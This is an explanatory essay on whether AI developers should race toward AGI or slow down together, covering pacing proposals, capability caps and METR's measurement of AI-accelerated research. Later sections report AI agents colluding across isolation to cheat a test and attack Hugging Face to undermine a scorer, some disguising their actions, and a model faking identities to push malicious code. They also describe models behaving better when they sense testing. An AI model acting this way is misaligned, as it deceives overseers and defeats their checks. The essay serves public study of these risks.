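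Such predictions have already influenced policy. Transformer attributes the Biden administration's limits on China's access to advanced chips partly to a belief that the first country with AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin, interviewed in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, calls the idea that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS." Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

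Hostile descriptions of a rival can also make cooperation less likely, even in an essay that calls for it. In a 2026 letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a freelance policy adviser argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger." The adviser cites a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against a common threat, but grants that the study did not cover political leaders.

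A race could also end in conflict before anyone wins it. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought US companies were close to AGI. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a forum post, asks Americans to imagine the reverse, with China about six months ahead in public, rumored to have much stronger models in secret, and refusing to discuss any limits. Americans who would find that intolerable should expect Chinese leaders to feel the same about an American lead.

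China might not slow down even if Americans spoke differently, because its companies have commercial reasons to continue and its government has military ones. But people who make the lesser-evil argument treat the rival's behavior as fixed, when it depends partly on what the other side says and does. Trump rejected the chief executives' proposal, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Later that month his administration set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline falls far short of an agreement on pace, but it is evidence that the two governments can cooperate on AI to some extent.

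### If nobody can prevent it

Some supporters of the fast route doubt that anyone's conduct makes much difference. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in the same order and in the same way, whatever people choose. They compare civilization to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that makes simulated workplaces and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy," according to its launch statement (quoted in Mowshowitz, *You Better Mechanize*). They are defending the development of AI agents that replace workers rather than tools that assist them, but their reasoning would apply to any faster route to AGI.

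Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminum. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico, they found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a standing army in a civilization that had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

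Taken literally, the argument that AGI is inevitable contradicts the argument for getting there first. If people will build AGI in roughly the same way whatever anyone chooses, a careful developer gains nothing by beating a careless one. Amodei thinks the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. Someone can consistently believe that AGI is inevitable but not guaranteed to be safe, but they are then making the lesser-evil argument again and have to show that their own participation makes AGI safer.

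Inevitability is not a reason to take part, either, because if refusing changes nothing, neither does helping. Barnett and colleagues give a separate reason, which is that full automation is desirable and people should speed it up.

Even on their own account, feasibility also doesn't prove inevitability. They accept that human cloning has been feasible for about a generation without anyone developing it. They explain that cloning would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage, and that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas. They claim more narrowly that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, as nuclear weapons did. AGI might well meet that condition, but someone still has to show that it does, and that no slower route would be a good enough substitute, as coal was for nuclear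 power.

The simultaneous inventions show that one inventor can replace another. If Hall had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminum from Héroult, which is a good reason to doubt that one company's refusal would stop AGI. But nobody was trying to stop both men, so the case tells us little about a rule that binds everyone. The examples are also all technologies that people did build, so they can't show how often societies passed one up.

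Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, offers counterexamples to the claim that technologies are inevitable. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The ancient Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Defenders of inevitability can reply that wheels did eventually reach Mexico. Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to test, because any technology that people decline can count as unimportant or merely late. To answer him, Barnett and colleagues would have to specify in advance which technologies are decisive and how long a refusal must last before it counts against their theory.

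They concede that delaying or regulating a technology "may be possible," even though giving it up entirely is not. This is a more serious problem for their argument because, like Bostrom's conjecture, it leaves room for a slower route to AGI.

People may also have a choice between designs that serve the same purpose. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of household refrigerators, which could have run on natural gas. They use electric motors because the power industry influenced consumers decades ago, not because electricity was bound to win. In *Human Agency at Stake*, a blogger who accepts that automation is inevitable argues that people still decide where to use it, how fast, and for whose benefit.

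*The future of AI is already written* ends with a job advertisement inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable." Drago replies that nobody needs to recruit for something that will happen regardless. He adds that the AI boom came from choices, such as Google's decision to publish its research on the Transformer and the donations that started OpenAI as a nonprofit. The founders can consistently believe that full automation is certain and still want it sooner. But then the date isn't fixed, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about when AGI should arrive.

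### Urgent benefits and an unproven danger

The remaining argument needs neither a rival nor a fixed future. Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, made it in October 2010 in a blog post on the website of the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He was answering the Singularity Institute, the earlier name of MIRI, where he had once held the title of director of research. What he called its "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He had not found a clear argument for this, so he reconstructed one from four premises:

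1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that humans have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless that process starts from a provably friendly design, it will probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

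Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the others. Human values have changed throughout history, which suggested to him that they are robust. He thought runaway self-improvement was possible, but only after AI had progressed fairly gradually to the level of a highly intelligent human. He wrote that showing that something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely.

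He also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. Nobody knows how to turn "friendly" into an exact mathematical goal, and he suspected that any system efficient enough to run on realistic computers would be partly unpredictable. He proposed building early systems instead, such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and assistants for scientists, and studying their ethics along with their abilities. Humanity could then decide what to do next, and might decide to pause.

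One commenter told Goertzel that working on AGI without complete certainty of its safety amounted to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel replied that people who avoid building beneficial AGI because of speculative worries are "killing my grandma," since AGI could cure diseases and greatly extend lives. He also hoped that it would protect people from other dangerous technologies. Barnett and colleagues make a similar case for accelerating automation, which they say could bring cures that "dramatically extend the lifespans of billions of people alive today." People who reason this way believe that if a method for building AGI works, each year of delay means the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived to benefit from it.

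The argument works only if the benefits require AGI, not just narrower medical tools, and reach patients soon after AGI arrives. Scientists designed the first Covid vaccines within weeks, but testing and manufacturing them took much longer. AGI might shorten those steps too, but it would not by itself make anyone pay for treatment in poor countries. The chance of catastrophe also has to be low enough to justify the gamble, and calling the danger unproven does not show that it is. Amodei's hope that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years is also unproven, so a developer who acts on it can't dismiss a forecast of disaster just for being unproven.

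Supporters and critics of this argument mostly want the same things. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures to each new danger, as they have before, while Yampolskiy thinks some failures would leave nobody alive to do so. Podcast guests are not a representative sample and may not give their real reasons, but the comparison suggests that evidence could narrow the dispute.

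LeCun also holds that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting, decisive advantage. If he is right, a reckless company or a Chinese lead would be less dangerous. That is a reason for optimism about AGI, but it also gives a careful developer less reason to hurry to build it first.

In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), Goertzel also rejects the idea that "we must get the AGI into the right hands," because he thinks every person and institution has harmful motives. He still considers Yudkowsky's thesis "extremely incorrect," and he thinks Amodei's proposal comes from self-interest and elitism as well as sincere worry. But he now finds much of what the worried researchers say reasonable, including that the risks are real and that developers are not being careful enough.

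By 2026 developers had carried out much of the experiment that Goertzel proposed in 2010, and Amodei sees the results as a reason to slow down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He feels the harm that waiting can do, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He still wants to slow down, provided Anthropic's competitors do the same.

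## The case for slowing down together

A third position is based on Amodei's proviso that Anthropic's competitors slow down too. People who hold it think the fast route is too dangerous to take at full speed, but that a company holding back alone falls behind without reducing the danger much. They want a limit that binds every leading developer at once.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, former US Treasury official Connor Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Investors also discourage them from slowing down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after their leaders called for a slowdown.

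A company may be willing to take the slower route if it knows its rival will too. Suppose, using the risks from the earlier example, that the danger is 5% if both companies take the slower route and 20% if either takes the fast one. A company that expects its rival to race faces 20% whatever it does, but if it knows its rival is waiting, it can keep the risk at 5% by waiting too, and it may prefer that to a better chance of winning the market. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and inspections that both companies trust might be enough to sustain an agreement in it. A prisoner's dilemma is harder to escape because each company would rather race even if it knew its rival was holding back, so an agreement would also need penalties.

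### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and OpenAI's two most senior researchers, Pachocki and Mark Chen. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and senior people at Google DeepMind also signed.

They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the world may need "the option to buy time" to deal with the risks. They asked only that the US government support international work on the technical and political tools needed to pace automated AI development.

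The statement asked for tools, which allowed people with different views to sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, was more cautious. He signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge matters in an assurance game, where a company that privately wants to slow down can do so only if it knows that its rivals want to as well. The signatures are weaker evidence of what the companies would do, since signing required little of the signatories and committed no employer to anything.

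### Amodei's three steps

On September 12 Amodei asked for an actual slowdown, giving two reasons in his first essay on pacing. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. He feared that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as misaligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

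By pacing, Amodei means that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organization, such as the evaluator METR, ongoing access like that of its own employees. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess the training process as well as finished models.
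2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The other steps depend heavily on the first, because a company can't rely on a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can see what is happening inside the rival. Amodei points to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for the others.

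Rival companies endorsed the idea within a day. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) lists Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among its supporters. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most of them use, had disagreed two days earlier. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares, and later that month he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

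On September 29, after rejecting the slowdown, Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei viewed the accord more favorably, writing that it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

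### A speed limit on self-improvement

In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei outlined legislation that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. They would also have to admit embedded evaluators and submit to tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

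Amodei's most specific proposal is that for perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model, it could not use that model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor from running out of control. He treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from models making chips run calculations more efficiently, which companies have allowed for years, to models building their own successors without anyone understanding how. He wants a line drawn between the two.

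Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so they would lose less time than they spent waiting. Suppose a new model would let them work one and a half times as fast. During a 60-day wait, they would do work that would take 40 days with the new model, so they would lose 20 days. If the new model made them ten times as fast, they would lose 54 days. The limit therefore delays research most when each new model would speed it up the most, which is when Amodei most wants the delay.

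*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the total effect using a simulation built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the same project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modeling, so they don't confirm each other, and Lifland says his are highly uncertain. All the estimated delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment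 work.

Outsiders would struggle to spot a breach because the company would be running its own model on its own computers. Embedded evaluators could check which models the research teams had used, but they would also have to judge what the work was for. The rule covers work that makes future models more capable, and some safety research does that too. A company might also stay within the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater" capability, unless the agency added the steps together.

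### Slowing the car or stopping it

Some people who fear the fast route think this is much too weak. Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe thing to do is stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50, because Anthropic had limited its own wait to only 14 days.

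Amodei rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable. He worries about authoritarian states, but he also believes that people can build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well instead of arguing for it. Martin traces the preference for pacing to "a collective fatalism in the industry," the belief that if a technology is possible, someone will eventually invent it. On that view, an indefinite pause is impractical, but slowing down a little might give people time to get the safeguards right. This reasoning again infers that a technology is inevitable because it is feasible, but here the inference supports moderate limits rather than none.

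Lifland would go much further than Amodei but supports several of his proposals, including evaluators, mandatory tests and a longer waiting period. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, and thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. He would rather cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research than block models until their safeguards are good enough. Given the state of the science, he expects officials and companies to dispute whether a model's risk is acceptable. An inspector can measure computing power without settling that dispute.

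### A cap on capability

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a different proposal on the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people." *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and developers must show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

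According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic's plan would limit the speed of research, while OpenAI's would limit how capable AI can become. Anthropic's waiting period would delay more capable AI without setting a limit on its capabilities. OpenAI's cap would hold AI at a given level until the safeguards were ready, but companies could race to reach that level.

Companies need a common measure of capability to enforce a cap. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from data. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 2 means roughly that the prediction is as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely continuations. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's results as logarithms. GPT-3.5,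 the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Small differences in the score can therefore correspond to very large differences in what a model can do.

Kaplan raised two difficulties on December 4. Each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so their scores are not comparable. A model can also become more capable without a better score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored about 0.904 but rate 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference arose after pretraining, in stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score highly. Kaplan argued that if companies cap pretraining alone, they will expand reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path."

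An outside evaluator could deal with the first difficulty by keeping one secret test for every company. The second is more serious, because a company could stay within a limit on perplexity and still build the kind of system the limit was meant to prevent. Altman and Brockman suggest combining perplexity with other evaluations but, as Constantin notes, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Kaplan's reply included embedded evaluators, who could at least tell rivals whether a company had crossed a limit.

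### The Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also called for international limits on November 30. Britain will lead the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, the public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

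The plan provides for oversight but sets no limit on the speed of development or on capability, although the first guardrail could rule out a system that nobody can control. Incident reports and independent checks would be the main ways to discover a breach. A company could leave details out of its own report, so the experts would need enough access to notice. Burnham has announced no penalties. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

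### Self-interest and competition law

Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, by which he means spreading fear to get rules that suit the company. Amodei acknowledges that people make this accusation when Anthropic campaigns for regulation. One of his own arguments gives the accusation some support. He says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage," and a rule that holds every company to the same pace tends to keep the leading company ahead.

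The waiting period would probably have a different effect, because it applies to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. The leading company would be delayed first, while those behind could catch up. Embedded evaluators would also be a strange choice for a company that wanted regulation only for show. Neither point proves that Anthropic is disinterested, but a rule can be good even if its sponsor profits from it. Suspicion of Anthropic's motives is a better reason to have someone else write the details than to have no rule.

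The companies also have a legal reason to involve the government. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a pact to delay better models could look like one of those agreements. Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Each company was free to slow down alone, but a joint promise to do so could be unlawful, which partly answers Sacks's question about why the chief executives wanted permission.

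A law that sets the same waiting period for every company would avoid the problem with competition law, since the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from competition law. Companies can start work on evaluation methods before either happens, and Schulman urged them to begin designing ways to coordinate even before the government was involved.

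### Slowing down without China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports, but compliance would be harder to verify in China than at home. Foreign evaluators would need access to Chinese laboratories to check a waiting period, and American laboratories would presumably have to admit Chinese evaluators in return. Perplexity scores would also be hard to trust if each country reported its own. A cap on computing power might be more practical because large data centers are hard to hide, although inspectors would still need to know what the chips were being used for.

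Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This would test the claim that China will never slow down, though the United States would give up some of its lead. The Manchester Compact would be a less drastic way to begin, since China belongs to the G20.

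How long the democracies can slow down without China depends on how far ahead they are. In June, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months. Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day wait to cause a delay of about four months, so even on Sacks's figures the United States could adopt the rule and probably stay ahead. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would require either a much longer lead or China's agreement.

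## How dangerous is the fast route, and can that be known in advance?

The 20% and 5% risks in the earlier example were invented, and people who disagree about the fast route would often choose very different figures. Using AI to do AI research is the best test of whether anyone can estimate these risks better than by guessing. Developers already do some of it, and in 2026 outsiders began to measure how fast it was going and investigate what had gone wrong.

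### The feedback loop and what could damp it

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. First, a more capable model can do more of AI researchers' work. Second, this extra labor increases total research effort, although researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Third, the greater effort produces a more capable model, which starts the next round.

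The loop speeds up only if, with each new model, research speed grows by a larger factor than the work needed to build the next one. Suppose one model takes 12 months to build, and each model lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast as the one before. If each model takes 1.2 times as much work as the last, the next three take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If each takes twice as much work, they take 16, 21 and 28 months, so the loop slows down even though AI keeps speeding up the research.

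Improvements get harder because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Limited computing power could also slow the feedback loop. AI might propose a hundred experiments while a person proposes one, but the company still needs chips to run them, and an experiment that needs a month of training takes a month however quickly AI wrote the code. Work that AI does badly could hold up the rest. A commenter on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa considers the case where coding once took half of researchers' time. If the other half goes no faster, even instant coding can only double their output.

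*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working if a company's overall rate of progress has doubled. Models improve through better methods and larger training runs. If the two used to contribute equally, and training runs grow no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra then assumes that progress in methods depends equally on labor and on computing power for experiments, rising with the square root of each. With no extra computing power, tripling that progress takes nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty and for the easy discoveries having already been made, she guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labor by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve, but people's reports of their own speed are weak evidence.

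Speed is dangerous in itself because it leaves less time to find and fix faults. If testers need three months to find a fault and developers release a new model every six, the developers have three months to fix it before the next release. With a release every three months, the next model already has the fault by the time testers find it. AI can speed up testing too, but not for faults that appear only after months of use.

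### How fast AI research is speeding up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public measurement so far. METR, a nonprofit, had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training runs, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

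The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

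METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that computing power for experiments also matters. Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give its researchers more of this computing power once AI had made them faster. He calculates that counting the increase brings AI's share below half. If he is right, governments could slow the loop considerably by limiting computing power for research, as Lifland proposes.

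Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted details about the bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capability and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

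METR also tracks how long a task AI can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. Someone still needs to check the model's work on such tasks, because it fails the other half. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

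In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its AI model, Claude, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. But six months of data give little indication of where Claude's share will level off. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who had led the work, and their ratings may overstate Claude's role.

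AI still contributes less where research needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models more easily in these fields because a computer can check the answers. METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life."

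Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. The doubling at Anthropic counts against the view that labor achieves little without more computing power, though a shortage of it could still slow the loop later. Even without runaway acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, a pace he thinks people can't handle.

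### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented failure of 2026 began during a July test of how well OpenAI's agents could turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off the guardrails that would normally make the agents refuse, and they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site at OpenAI.

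*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) is one investigator's account of the findings. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and formed large teams to cheat on the test. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already found a way to get the answers, but believed an automatic scorer would check whether they had done so in the intended way. Most of them wanted information about the scorer so that they could undermine it. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), an early account, mistakenly said they were trying to steal the answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others, and in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators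 studied, an agent had disguised what it was doing.

The reported harm was a breach of some of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face itself detected the attack and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own.

The attack is weak evidence of a sudden jump in ability. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already given reason to expect that frontier models could do this. The agents' behavior was much more surprising. Cotra lists five things she got badly wrong before the investigation, including how many agents took part, what their goals were, and how readily they made sacrifices for one another. Benchmarks had shown that models could break into computer systems, but not that hundreds of agents would do it together without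 instructions.

Agents with the same tendencies and more ability would probably do more damage and be harder to catch. Amodei's warning about a swarm that takes over the internet relies on this inference. But the tendencies come from training, which developers can change. Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels like "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. That is her impression, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance. The agents were trying to do well on a test, which is very different from seeking power over people. Still, agents that attack a company for a better score might do worse for a larger reward.

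Skeptics can fairly say that the harm was limited, the guardrails were off, and the victim noticed. In another case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute and pressed a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. Developers can also fix the faults they know about. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this. If every dangerous fault first appears in a mild form and developers fix it in time, they might be able to take the fast route safely. That becomes less likely if, as Conitzer observed, new models keep failing in new ways.

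### What experts estimate

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One group of respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Many respondents probably had no settled figure in mind.

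The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more considered answers in a 2022 tournament. AI specialists and "superforecasters," people with strong records of predicting world events, exchanged arguments for months. Afterward, the specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%. The arguments did little to narrow the gap between the groups. People who already fear AI may be more likely to specialize in its risks, while superforecasters built their records on questions that were usually resolved within a few years.

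Both studies predate the systems now in dispute. More recent figures come mainly from prominent individuals, such as Amodei's 25% for catastrophic harm and the estimates above 90% from MIRI's research leaders. The highest of all these figures is more than 200 times the lowest. Russell's standard would rule out AI development at any of them, because even the lowest, 0.4%, is thousands of times his limit when spread over the rest of the century. Aaronson's 2% limit would allow development to continue on the superforecasters' estimate but not on the specialists'.

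None of these figures can replace the 20% and 5% in the example, because the respondents estimated the risk of the future they expected, including any slowdown or regulation they thought likely. To compare the two routes, someone would have to ask the same people about the risk of each.

### Evidence before the system exists

Decisive evidence that a system could cause a catastrophe may not exist until someone has built the system, and by then it may be too late to act. Before that point, people can argue from theory or from how weaker systems behave, or they can require the developer to make the case that the system is safe.

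Developers can observe weaker systems, but they learn little when a system passes a test it can recognize. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them, and that they behave better then. Suppose a developer thinks a new system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a safe system would pass the test 95% of the time. If a dangerous system would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. If a dangerous system would recognize the test and pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 17%. A failure is more informative, because a system has little reason to pretend to be dangerous.

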